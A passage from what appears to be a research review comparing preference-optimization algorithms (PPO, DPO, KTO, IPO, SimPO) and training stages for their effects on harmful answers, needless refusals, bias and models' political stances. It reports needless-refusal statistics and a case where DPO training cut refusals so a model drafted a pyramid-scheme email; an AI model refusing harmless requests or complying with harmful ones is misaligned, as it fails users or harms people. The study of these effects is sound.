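| Stereotypical bias | Agreement with biased statements | +150% | SFT |
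| Ethics | Failure to recognize wrong actions | −31% (an improvement) | SFT, then PPO or DPO |
| Truthfulness | Correct choices on TruthfulQA | −25% | SFT |
| Privacy | Disclosure of information given in confidence | +12% | PPO or DPO |

PPO and DPO had similar effects on these tests, and the choice between them mattered less than the training they shared. The average failure rate on ethics was 56.8% before training, 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO. Models trained with either algorithm had bias scores above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.4 for the base models.

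The opposite results for ethics and bias may have the same cause. Li and colleagues suggest that bias rose because training on helpfulness data made the models more likely to agree with users. "Yes" is always the undesirable answer in the bias test, which asks whether the model agrees with biased statements, and always the correct answer in the ethics test, which asks whether wrong actions are wrong. A model that answers "yes" more often would therefore do worse on bias and better on ethics without any change in its moral judgement.

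The data may explain the toxicity result. A commercial toxicity detector rated 5.7% of the chosen answers and 8.6% of the rejected ones as highly toxic. SFT imitates the chosen answers, including the toxic ones, while PPO and DPO push the model away from the rejected answers, which are usually worse. These two small effects roughly cancel out.

Training on HH-RLHF preferences does not always make a model less truthful. Ivison and colleagues used HH-RLHF only for preference optimization, on a model whose SFT data came from elsewhere, and truthfulness rose by 3.4 points with DPO and 1.4 with PPO.

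### Later comparisons on the same safety data

In early 2025, *Safe at the Margins* still described DPO's role in safety training as underexplored. Several studies have since compared algorithms on shared safety data, and their results differ far more than the 2024 results for PPO and DPO did.

#### Four algorithms on one model

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, trained one SFT version of Llama 7B separately with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO. The training data combined general instructions with about 10,800 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, each with one safe and one unsafe answer. The table shows harmful-answer rates on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and from two datasets not used in training. The last column gives each model's highest rate of needless refusals across three sets of ordinary instructions. All figures are percentages, measured at a temperature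 of 0.1.

| | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 17.4 | 57.9 | 91.4 | 1.3 |
| DPO | 1.9 | 12.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| PPO | 6.1 | 18.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| KTO | 4.5 | 31.2 | 37.1 | 1.5 |
| ORPO | 7.4 | 39.0 | 50.1 | 1.5 |
| Spread across the four algorithms | 5.5 | 26.4 | 49.7 | 0.8 |

The spread is 5.5 points on prompts like those used in training, about as small as many of the spreads for helpfulness. It rises to 26 and 50 points on the unfamiliar prompts. Sampling error can't explain gaps this large, because with 700 BeaverTails prompts the standard error of each rate is less than 2 points.

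The safest models may still be too quick to refuse harmless requests, even though their measured rates of needless refusal were low. Janiak and colleagues measured these rates on ordinary instructions, while XSTest uses harmless requests that look dangerous. A cautious model could accept nearly all the ordinary instructions and still refuse many requests like those in XSTest.

Hyperparameter settings may explain part of the spread. Janiak and colleagues tuned only PPO's KL penalty, because false refusals rose steeply when the model moved too far from the reference policy. They used a beta of 0.5 for KTO and 0.1 for DPO, which may have kept the KTO model closer to the unsafe starting checkpoint.

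#### Six losses in ten languages

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced a new safety method in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* and compared it with existing losses. They trained on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested in these and six other languages. The table shows average harmful-answer rates for two of their models and four of the losses.

| | Qwen 3 8B, MultiJail | Qwen 3 8B, PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama 3 8B, MultiJail | Llama 3 8B, PKU-SafeRLHF |
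|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 21.7 | 22.1 | 21.2 | 15.8 |
| SFT | 17.1 | 19.0 | 8.5 | 5.2 |
| DPO | 19.5 | 18.9 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| KTO | 18.7 | 18.0 | 7.0 | 5.1 |
| ORPO | 19.1 | 18.9 | 11.1 | 10.3 |
| SimPO | 19.3 | 18.6 | 11.1 | 10.4 |
| Spread across the four losses | 0.8 | 0.9 | 4.1 | 5.3 |

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of loss. Both models began with a rate of about 21% on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in many languages. The four losses lowered it by an average of 11.8 percentage points on Llama but by only 2.5 on Qwen.

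Most of the spread on Llama comes from Swahili, which was not one of the training languages. On MultiJail, the Swahili rate was 44% with KTO, 53% with DPO and 77% with both ORPO and SimPO, compared with 70% before training. Without Swahili, the spread across the four losses falls from 4.1 points to 0.9 on MultiJail and from 5.3 to 1.9 on PKU-SafeRLHF. As in the Llama 7B experiment, the losses differed most outside the training data, although they performed much more alike in most of the other untrained languages.

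Some of the safety gains came with a loss of general ability. On MMMLU, a multilingual knowledge test, Llama scored 48.2% before training, 41.5% after DPO and 33.8% after KTO, the safest of the four losses. A fifth loss, rDPO, which adapts DPO to unreliable labels, had the lowest MultiJail rate of any preference loss, 6.1%, but scored 22.9% on MMMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. A low harmful-answer rate may partly mean that the model has become worse at answering anything. Qin and colleagues do not report a needless-refusal rate in their main results, so those results can't show whether this happened.

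#### DPO and IPO on eight model families

Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, trained base models from eight families with SFT and then with DPO, IPO or SafeDPO on PKU-SafeRLHF. SafeDPO also changes the data by reversing pairs in which only the rejected answer is safe and dropping pairs in which neither answer is. On average, models trained with DPO or SafeDPO gave the fewest harmful answers but refused more harmless requests and wrote poorer responses. Models trained with IPO rarely refused harmless requests, but IPO improved safety only slightly.

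These results show a trade-off between the two error rates, but they do not establish that IPO is inherently less cautious. Cherednichenko and Klypa used each method's published default settings, and IPO's defaults may have changed the model less, which would also produce few needless refusals and little added safety. Comparing the algorithms at equal needless-refusal rates would distinguish between the two explanations.

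Settings that work for helpfulness may not work for safety. In Cherednichenko and Klypa's Llama 3.1 experiments, DPO's response quality collapsed at a beta of 0.01, which made the harmful-answer rate uninformative. Gorbatovski and colleagues had found that an even lower beta, 0.003, was best for general instructions on Llama 3.1 8B.

### How training can promote a third answer

Cherednichenko and Klypa also found that the probability of chosen answers fell sharply during training with DPO and SafeDPO. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Unintentional Unalignment* how this fall, called likelihood displacement, can shift probability to an answer outside the pair.

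Before choosing a token, a language model represents the text so far as a vector, $h$. Every token $z$ has its own vector, $W_z$, and the product $W_z\cdot h$ is the token's score. A higher score means a higher probability. For one-word answers, a DPO update moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$, from the rejected word towards the chosen one. If the words' own vectors stay fixed, an update of size $\eta$ changes the score of every word by

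$$\Delta_z=\eta\;W_z\cdot\big(W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\big)$$

Suppose a model can output only "No", "Never" or "Yes", and DPO trains it to prefer "No" to "Never". In this invented example, the first number in each vector represents how negative the word is, and $\eta$ is 0.5.

| | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (3, 1) | −1 | 85% | 45% |
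| Never (rejected) | (4, 0) | −2 | 10% | 2% |
| Yes | (−3, 1) | +2 | 5% | 53% |

The difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never" is (−1, 1). Subtracting removes most of what the two words have in common and leaves the difference in how negative they are. "No" is less negative, so moving in this direction favours "Yes". The DPO loss still improves, because the update makes "No" 23 times as likely as "Never", up from 8.5 times.

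Razin and colleagues observed this in real models trained on a single prompt. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%. After five training steps, "Yes" had gained 40 percentage points on average. The reversal of meaning was temporary in this case, because by step 25 most of the probability had moved to " no" (lowercase, with a leading space), which means the same as the chosen answer.

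For longer answers, the effect also depends on the vectors at every position. Write $H(y)$ for the sum of the vectors $h$ over the tokens of answer $y$. Razin and colleagues define a similarity score, CHES, as

$$\mathrm{CHES}=H(y_w)\cdot H(y_l)-\lVert H(y_w)\rVert^2$$

A high CHES score means that the model represents the two answers in a pair similarly. The test of this score used three models, trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different CHES levels. Training on higher-scoring pairs lowered the probability of the chosen answers more, while training on the lowest-scoring pairs raised it. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the effect, so a model can represent two answers similarly even when their wording differs.

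### Training towards refusals that reduced them

Displacement matters for safety when it shifts probability from refusals to harmful answers. Razin and colleagues tested this with the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, which already refused most unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the chosen answer. Otherwise, a small ranking model picked between them.

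Because the models were already fairly safe, both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Training with DPO on these pairs reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Refusal rates on the test prompts fell by similar amounts. After training, the Llama model wrote an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, although it had refused in both of its original answers to that prompt.

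Razin and colleagues tried three remedies: adding an SFT term to the loss, replacing the pairs with human-labelled ones from SORRY-Bench, and keeping only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Each human-labelled pair contained a refusal and a harmful answer. The table shows the average change in the log-probability of the chosen answers.

| | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 8B | Refusal rate |
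|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the original pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |

After filtering, the chosen answers still became much less likely, but the models refused more often. A fall in the chosen answers' probability is therefore not a reliable warning of harm. The effect on safety depends on which answers become more likely instead. Filtering removed pairs with high CHES scores, which tended to be two refusals or two harmful answers, so most of the remaining pairs contrasted a refusal with a harmful answer. Training on these pairs probably moved the lost probability to other refusals.

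Some of the benefit of filtering could come from training so little. The training set had about 370 prompts, so 5% is about 18 pairs, fewer than one batch of 32. Less training can't explain why refusals increased, but training on 18 randomly selected pairs would have been a useful control. The learning rate may also have made the original failure worse, because Razin and colleagues used the highest of five rates at which training remained stable.

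### Algorithm, data or their combination

Changing either the loss or the data alone prevented the drop in refusals, so the drop came from the combination of DPO and these preference pairs.

The problem may lie in the data, because a pair of refusals shows which wording is better but not whether to refuse. Xu and colleagues found that removing pairs with equally safe or equally unsafe answers greatly improved DPO's safety on SafeRLHF. Janiak and colleagues used only pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer in their Llama 7B experiment, which may help explain why DPO did so well there.

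On the other hand, most of the chosen answers in the SORRY-Bench experiment were refusals, so a method that simply made those answers more likely would probably not teach a model to comply. The weakness lies in pairwise losses, and Razin and colleagues found a similar drop in refusals with IPO. PPO might avoid the problem because it scores the model's new answers and could penalize harmful ones. PPO did well on SafeRLHF without the filtering that DPO needed, but Razin and colleagues did not test it on their pairs.

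The failure also shows a risk of training on a model's own answers, even though this usually improves results. As a model becomes safer, it more often writes two refusals to the same unsafe prompt. If developers collect new pairs without checking for pairs of refusals, each round could contain fewer useful contrasts and more of the pairs that reduced refusals here.

Displacement can also make a model too cautious. Cherednichenko and Klypa found that the probability of chosen answers fell under DPO, but their models became safer and refused more harmless requests. They blame displacement for the needless refusals and propose a loss that limits it. Their loss also changes how much weight each pair gets, so its better results do not show that displacement caused the refusals.

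### Models and seeds behind the evidence

These comparisons cover more kinds of model than most of the helpfulness experiments, but they include little repeated training.

| | Models | Algorithms | Training runs per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 4 | PPO, DPO | Unclear |
| Razin and colleagues, refusal experiment | 2 | DPO, IPO | 3 |
| Janiak and colleagues | 1 | PPO, DPO, KTO, ORPO | No repeats reported |
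| Qin and colleagues | 4 | DPO, KTO, ORPO, SimPO and two variants | No repeats reported |
| Cherednichenko and Klypa | 8 | DPO, IPO, SafeDPO | No repeats reported |

Li and colleagues report error bars from five runs, but these seem to be repeated evaluations of the same trained models. The three runs by Razin and colleagues suggest that chance in training can affect results a great deal. For Llama 3 8B on the original pairs, the change in the chosen answers' log-probability averaged −48.1, with a standard deviation of 22.1. A 1-point spread across losses on Qwen could easily be noise. The 50-point spread on Llama 7B is much harder to attribute to noise, but it comes from one model with one set of results.

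Newer studies have better designs in some respects. *CompassDPO* (2026) compares DPO, IPO and several variants on four base models and uses two separate safety judges, so its results depend less on one judge's errors. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) trains Gemma 4 12B with five seeds and reports refusals of harmless and toxic requests separately. It keeps DPO fixed and changes the preference labels, with runs matched by seed, but the same design could compare algorithms.

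## Which training stage sets the values a model expresses

Many contested questions, such as whether a country should stop immigration, have no agreed safe answer, and a model can argue for either side or decline to take one. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) measured how much SFT, followed by PPO, DPO or SimPO, changed such answers at each stage. The experiments started from pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

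### From answers to stance probabilities

The questions come from PRISM, a dataset of 8,100 prompts on value-related subjects from people in 75 countries. Bhatia and colleagues reworded statements as questions, sorted them by topic and removed purely factual ones. They kept 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration, climate action and the death penalty.

Each model wrote five answers to every question. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. The model's stance on the topic is the average of GPT-4o's probabilities for the three labels over the five answers and the 50 questions, for example 0.30 support, 0.65 neutral and 0.05 oppose. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements by hand and agreed with 92% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same label as GPT-4o in 93% of 25,000 cases.

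Drift magnitude is the change in a stance's probability over one stage of training. If $v_s$ is the probability of stance $s$, then

$$M_s=v_s(\text{end})-v_s(\text{start})$$

The three magnitudes for a topic add up to zero, apart from rounding. Drift time is the share of training steps that pass before the probability comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value. If that takes 300 of 1,000 steps, the drift time is 0.3. Drift time means little when the magnitude is small, since a probability that hardly moves is inside that interval almost from the start.

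The neutral label covers both balanced answers and answers that avoid the question. A model can therefore be labeled neutral more often after learning a standard disclaimer, even if it would still take the same side when pressed.

### Two SFT datasets, two sets of stances

Bhatia and colleagues ran SFT on either WildChat, a set of real conversations between people and OpenAI's chatbots, or Alpaca, a set of mostly practical instructions with answers from an older OpenAI model. On immigration, WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer from Llama 3 3B by 0.38, while Alpaca raised it by 0.01 and raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Models trained on WildChat were also more neutral on the other topics. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this neutrality to WildChat's GPT-3.5 answers, which often avoid taking a position.

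Longer training doesn't explain the difference, even though the WildChat training set is more than five times as large as Alpaca's. The 0.38 shift had a drift time of 0.09 in a run of about 6,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 500, so it was complete at about the first checkpoint, after fewer steps than the whole Alpaca run.

One published example suggests that SFT on WildChat trained Qwen 3 4B to withhold a view that the pretrained model already expressed. Asked whether to "close the gates and stop immigration", the pretrained model answered no and praised immigrants' contributions. It again answered no after SFT on Alpaca. After SFT on WildChat, it first disclaimed any personal opinions, then listed arguments for both sides. We can't tell from a single question how common this is.

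### Preference optimization on UltraFeedback

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models on UltraFeedback and describe the resulting change in values as minimal. Their figures for Llama 3 3B after training on WildChat support that description less clearly. The table lists the drift magnitudes for support, neutrality and opposition, in that order.

| | Abortion | Immigration | Climate action |
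|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.05 / −0.05 / +0.01 | +0.11 / −0.10 / 0.00 | +0.20 / −0.18 / −0.01 |
| DPO | +0.07 / −0.13 / +0.06 | +0.02 / −0.12 / +0.10 | +0.01 / −0.10 / +0.10 |
| SimPO | +0.11 / −0.10 / 0.00 | +0.18 / −0.17 / −0.01 | +0.27 / −0.24 / −0.03 |

"Minimal" fairly describes the change on abortion, but not on climate action. A rise of 0.20 in support is equivalent to 10 of the 50 questions switching from neutral to supportive answers, and SimPO's rise of 0.27 is equivalent to 13 or 14. On immigration, SFT had raised neutrality by 0.38. PPO reversed about a quarter of that rise, and SimPO reversed almost half.

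The algorithms also had different effects. SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27, while DPO raised it by 0.01 and increased opposition instead. All three algorithms made the model less neutral on every topic in the table. UltraFeedback's labels may slightly favour answers that engage with a question over the disclaimers learned from WildChat, although Bhatia and colleagues did not test this.

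### The value gap

To explain why the changes were not larger, Bhatia and colleagues searched the preference datasets UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF for prompts similar to their own questions and had GPT-4o classify the stances of the chosen and rejected answers. The two groups had nearly the same distribution of stances, and the answers in a pair often differed only in style or tone. These datasets therefore have a small value gap, which is the difference in expressed values between chosen and rejected answers.

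When both answers in a preference pair express similar values, no algorithm can learn much about values from it. If both support immigration and the chosen one is clearer, the label rewards clarity. The optimum that PPO and DPO share in theory supports this, because training leaves the odds between supportive and neutral answers unchanged when they earn similar rewards. The pairs of refusals that Razin and colleagues used had a similar defect.

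UltraFeedback may also contain few answers about contested issues. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) compared the political leanings of OLMo, an open model, on 32 US Supreme Court cases with the stances in its post-training data. It found no significant correlation, but UltraFeedback had relevant documents for only 10 of the cases.

### Pairs that take opposite sides

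Bhatia and colleagues then built a dataset with a large value gap. They took 9,453 prompts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF on the 11 topics, and had Qwen 2.5 72B write two answers to each, one in favour of a position and one against it. They made one version in which the supportive answer was always the chosen one, and another with every label reversed.

The next table compares the change in support on UltraFeedback with the change on the synthetic pairs that favour support. Both columns are for Llama 3 3B after SFT on WildChat.

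| | Abortion, UltraFeedback | Abortion, synthetic | Immigration, UltraFeedback | Immigration, synthetic | Climate, UltraFeedback | Climate, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.05 | −0.01 | +0.11 | 0.00 | +0.20 | +0.05 |
| DPO | +0.07 | +0.84 | +0.02 | +0.53 | +0.01 | +0.44 |
| SimPO | +0.11 | +0.43 | +0.18 | +0.15 | +0.27 | +0.24 |
| Spread | 0.06 | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.39 |

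With DPO, widening the value gap had a large effect, even though the synthetic dataset is less than a sixth the size of UltraFeedback. On abortion, the spread between algorithms grew from 0.06 to 0.85. An experimenter who had used only UltraFeedback would have concluded that the choice of algorithm hardly affects the model's stance. Unless the preference pairs differ in the quality being measured, a small spread is not evidence that the algorithms behave alike.

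The value gap explains the results for the other two algorithms less well. SimPO shifted the model's stance on immigration and climate action about as far with UltraFeedback as with pairs designed to change that stance, and PPO shifted it further with UltraFeedback. Both algorithms ran for many more training steps on UltraFeedback, the larger dataset, which may partly explain these results.

#### Training with and against the starting stance

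Bhatia and colleagues conclude that PPO largely preserves the stance from SFT and that SimPO makes modest changes. They find that DPO amplifies the chosen stance when the starting checkpoint already leans that way, and otherwise only partly shifts the model towards it. These conclusions can be checked by averaging their published figures over all 11 topics. Each figure is the change in the probability of the stance that the labels favoured.

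| | Llama 3 3B, support favoured | Llama 3 3B, opposition favoured | Qwen 3 4B, support favoured | Qwen 3 4B, opposition favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.05 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| DPO | +0.42 | +0.49 | +0.44 | +0.23 |
| SimPO | +0.17 | +0.01 | +0.15 | 0.00 |

After SFT, the models supported most topics more often than they opposed them, so training towards opposition usually went against their existing lean. DPO followed that lean on Qwen, where it shifted support about twice as far as opposition, but not on Llama. With labels against abortion, it raised Llama's probability of opposition by 0.90, so that probability must have started at 0.10 or less and ended at 0.90 or more. SimPO depended more consistently on the starting checkpoint, as it made both models more supportive but barely moved either towards opposition.

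The stability of expressed values under PPO has at least one apparent exception. For one model that began with SFT on Alpaca, the paper reports that opposition to climate action rose by 0.42 after PPO. However, that part of the appendix lists identical magnitudes for two different models, so at least one set is probably a misprint.

The algorithms' settings also differed. DPO's learning rate was 0.00001, 20 times the rate used for PPO and SimPO, so its larger shifts may be partly due to larger steps. The higher rate doesn't explain why DPO changed so little on UltraFeedback, because the paper lists only one learning rate for DPO. PPO's stability also depends on its KL penalty, and Bhatia and colleagues found larger shifts when they lowered beta. A fair test of whether PPO preserves values better than DPO would compare them at the same KL divergence from the starting checkpoint.

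### Changing a stance that training has already set

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested more directly which later stages can undo the effects of an earlier one. They used survey questions that the majorities of two groups, such as US Democrats and Republicans, answer differently. From these they built 11 training sets, in which one group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. They trained three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with SFT, followed in some runs by DPO, GRPO or both.

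The agreement score is the number of a model's answers that match one group's majority, divided by the number that match either group's. A score of 0.5 means the model favours neither group. SFT alone gave Llama 3.1 8B Democrat-agreement scores from 0.00 to 0.99, depending on the mixture. SFT could therefore give the model almost any political stance on questions the training data covered, whatever the model had learned in pretraining.

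A second round of SFT could reset that stance. Wherever the model started, a mixture between 40% and 60% brought its score back to 0.5. With DPO, a balanced mixture left the models close to their earlier stance, and the most extreme models needed a clear majority of answers from the other group. In some training sequences that included GRPO, no mixture restored balance.

These results help explain the two findings on DPO by Bhatia and colleagues. UltraFeedback's chosen and rejected answers express similar values, so DPO mostly keeps the stance from SFT. The synthetic pairs all favour one side, so DPO can override that stance. SFT's apparent dominance is therefore partly due to the data that developers usually give to each stage. It is also partly due to SFT itself, since a balanced mixture reset a stance under SFT but had little effect under DPO.

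When Liu and colleagues varied the sequence of algorithms, the base model and the type of group, the sequence had the largest effect on how far a model exaggerated the imbalance in its data. For example, a model trained on 70% Democratic answers might agree with Democrats on well over 70% of the questions. Sequences ending in GRPO exaggerated the imbalance least. These results apply to multiple-choice answers given directly, and when the models reasoned before answering, their scores stayed close to the mixture in the data.

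The first stage can also have effects that don't show in ordinary answers. Liu and colleagues tried several interventions to change trained models' answers. Under one called Override, models that had leaned Republican since the first stage had a flip rate of 0.02, compared with 0.10 for models that had been neutral until the final stage.

### The share of pretraining

Bhatia and colleagues studied only post-training and left pretraining's contribution to future work. Several other studies are relevant to pretraining's contribution, but none measures pretraining, SFT and preference optimization on the same scale.

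*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compares the political stances of OLMo 3 after successive stages of training. The stances point in the same direction at every stage and differ only in strength. The pretrained version had no statistically significant stance on two of the eight policy issues, perhaps because base models follow instructions poorly. The pattern suggests that pretraining sets the direction of a model's politics and later training makes it easier to see. The pattern would look much the same, however, if the post-training data leaned in the same direction as the pretraining data.

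Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical preference data and settings. Each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while the Gemma-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love". The word probabilities of the two pretrained models showed the same difference before any assistant training.

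In one pair of runs, the gap narrowed over the first third of training and then stayed about the same. Across datasets of different sizes, mitigating the difference between reward models based on Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more, which is more than UltraFeedback contains. Reward models based on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Pretraining can therefore influence the result of PPO through the reward model as well as through the model being trained. The evidence is limited to very short answers, and Christian and colleagues did not use these reward models to train an assistant.

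In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025), Murthy, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF with DPO or PPO, covering all eight combinations of model, preference data and algorithm. Each trained model then chose what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake. From these choices, the researchers estimated how much weight the model gave to being informative, being kind and appearing to be both.

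Qwen gave more weight to being informative than Llama did under both datasets and both algorithms. Training on UltraFeedback raised that weight compared with HH-RLHF, but the difference between the models remained. PPO and DPO mostly gave similar results, except on the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. PPO brought all four combinations of model and dataset to a similar balance, while DPO left a difference between Qwen and Llama.

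Murthy and colleagues attribute the lasting difference to the choice of base model and its pretraining data. But both starting models had already received instruction training from their developers, which could equally be the source. The similarity of PPO and DPO is also weak evidence, because each ran for only one pass through the data, and PPO's reward model had been trained on parts of both preference datasets.

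Adding a value before SFT avoids the problem of unknown earlier training. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, began with a Llama 3.1 8B model that had received extra training on synthetic documents about compassion. They then trained it on either general helpfulness data or programming data, using SFT and GRPO. On a test of moral concern for animals, the models trained on programming data scored 32 percentage points higher than those trained on helpfulness data on English questions, and 26 points higher on questions in other languages. How much of an earlier value survives therefore depends heavily on the content of the later training data, even when that data has nothing to do with animals.

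## What the ordering of effect sizes implies about the origin of alignment

In many of these experiments, changing the data or the model mattered more than changing the algorithm. From there it is tempting to conclude that pretraining is the main source of an assistant's alignment. Written out in full, the argument has six steps:

1. With the same starting checkpoint and preference data, well-tuned algorithms produce assistants that score about the same.
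2. Changing the data or the model usually makes a larger difference.
3. Preference optimization therefore contributes little to an assistant's alignment.
4. Whatever preference optimization does not contribute was already in the starting checkpoint.
5. What was in the starting checkpoint came mostly from pretraining.
6. An assistant's alignment therefore comes mostly from pretraining.

Steps 1 and 2 are roughly right for helpfulness, though not for every safety test or for preference pairs that take opposite sides on a contested question. The argument fails at step 3, which is about preference training compared with none. Every algorithm compared in step 1 applies some preference training, so their similar results can't show what would happen without it. On AlpacaEval 2, even the worst of the eight losses that Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned on Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.5 points above the SFT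 checkpoint.

Step 5 fails too, because the starting checkpoint has usually been through SFT. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, SFT produced most of Tülu 2's safety score, so most of that safety would have come from post-training even if preference optimization had contributed nothing.

### Why a small spread does not mean a small contribution

The geneticist Richard Lewontin objected to a similar inference in 1974. His paper, reprinted as *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006), is about attempts to measure how much genes and environment each determine human traits. If two men lay bricks, we can compare their contributions to a wall by counting the bricks each laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd, because the wall needs both.

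Researchers avoid this problem by asking how much of the variation between individuals is associated with variation in their genes. Lewontin argues that this answers a different question, because genetic differences can account for all the variation in a trait within a population even when a simple change in the environment could alter the trait completely. He points out that inherited metabolic diseases would otherwise be untreatable.

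An invented example shows how this applies to preference training. Suppose an assistant's safety score is

$$40 + 50\,s\,g$$

where $s$ is the strength of the preference training, from 0 to 1, and $g$ is the share of preference pairs that teach the desired behaviour.

| | Dataset A ($g=0.2$) | Dataset B ($g=1$) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training ($s=0$) | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Algorithm X ($s=0.9$) | 49 | 85 | 67 |
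| Algorithm Y ($s=1$) | 50 | 90 | 70 |

An experimenter who compares algorithms X and Y finds an average difference of 38 points between the datasets and 3 points between the algorithms, so the dataset accounts for 99% of the variation. If the experimenter instead compares Y with no preference training, the average difference is 20 points between the datasets and 30 points between training and no training. Training then accounts for 53% of the variation and the dataset for 24%. The formula and both datasets are the same, but widening the range of one factor has reversed the order of the effect sizes.

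Lewontin calls such an analysis local because the result depends on which conditions are in the sample. This does not apply if the effects are additive, meaning that each factor makes the same difference at every level of the other. A small measured interaction does not prove that the effects are additive. In the example, the formula multiplies the dataset and algorithm factors, yet their interaction accounts for only 0.3% of the variation when the comparison covers algorithms X and Y. Adding a no-training condition raises that share to 24%.

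The same reasoning applies to claims that SFT is the main source of alignment. An experiment that starts every run from one pretrained model cannot measure what pretraining contributed. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) makes that measurement possible for mathematics by adapting a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model to GSM8K in many ways, from both random and pretrained weights. The best accuracy was 1.1% from random weights and 67.6% from pretrained weights.

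Factors such as "dataset" and "base model" present a further difficulty. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticizes Lewontin's own examples for blurring the difference between an effect and the measurable factor that produces it. Farmers may find that a crop grows better in one place than in another without knowing whether soil or rainfall explains the difference. Similarly, we know that training on Chatbot Arena made Tülu 2 less safe, but not which property of the data was responsible.

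### Four explanations and their predictions

At least four explanations are compatible with a small spread between algorithms.

- Pretraining supplies the behaviour, and later training selects it. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, named this view the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, defend it, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues defend a revised version.
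- The SFT and preference data supply the behaviour. Bhatia and colleagues hold this view about expressed values, for which they consider SFT the dominant stage. Ivison and colleagues consider preference data the most important part of preference training.
- The algorithms agree because they share an objective, preference labels and a starting checkpoint. The derivation of DPO by Rafailov and colleagues is the theoretical basis for this explanation.
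- The measures are too coarse to detect real differences. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) gives an example of this problem. Lin and colleagues also complain that overall win rates are coarse, although they favour the pretraining explanation.

The explanations can all be true at once, since the first two concern where behaviour comes from and the other two concern why algorithms look alike. They still lead to different predictions.

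| | New base model, same data | Reversed preference labels | No SFT | A stronger test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Behaviour changes with the base model | Behaviour changes only if the base model can already produce the opposite | A good prompt brings out the behaviour | Algorithms still agree |
| Post-training data | Behaviour stays much the same | Behaviour reverses | Behaviour is missing until other data supply it | Results depend on what the data cover |
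| Shared training | Algorithms still agree | All algorithms shift together | Algorithms still agree | Algorithms still agree |
| Coarse measures | Scores still look alike | Average scores may hide the change | No clear prediction | Algorithms differ more |

Researchers have tested each of these situations at least partly, though usually with only one or two of the explanations in mind.

### The case for pretraining

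#### LIMA and URIAL

LIMA is a 65-billion-parameter Llama model that Zhou and colleagues trained with SFT on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. People judged its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, and equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. LIMA also tended to beat a Llama model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues concluded that models acquire almost all their knowledge in pretraining and that alignment mainly teaches them a style of answering.

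The results show that a strong base model needs few examples, but the choice of examples still mattered. In a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter model and 2,000 examples, filtering for quality raised helpfulness by half a point on a six-point scale. LIMA's training set included 13 prompts with toxic or malicious content, with handwritten answers that partly or fully refused. The trained model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 that had malicious intent. Some of its safe behavior may come from those 13 examples.

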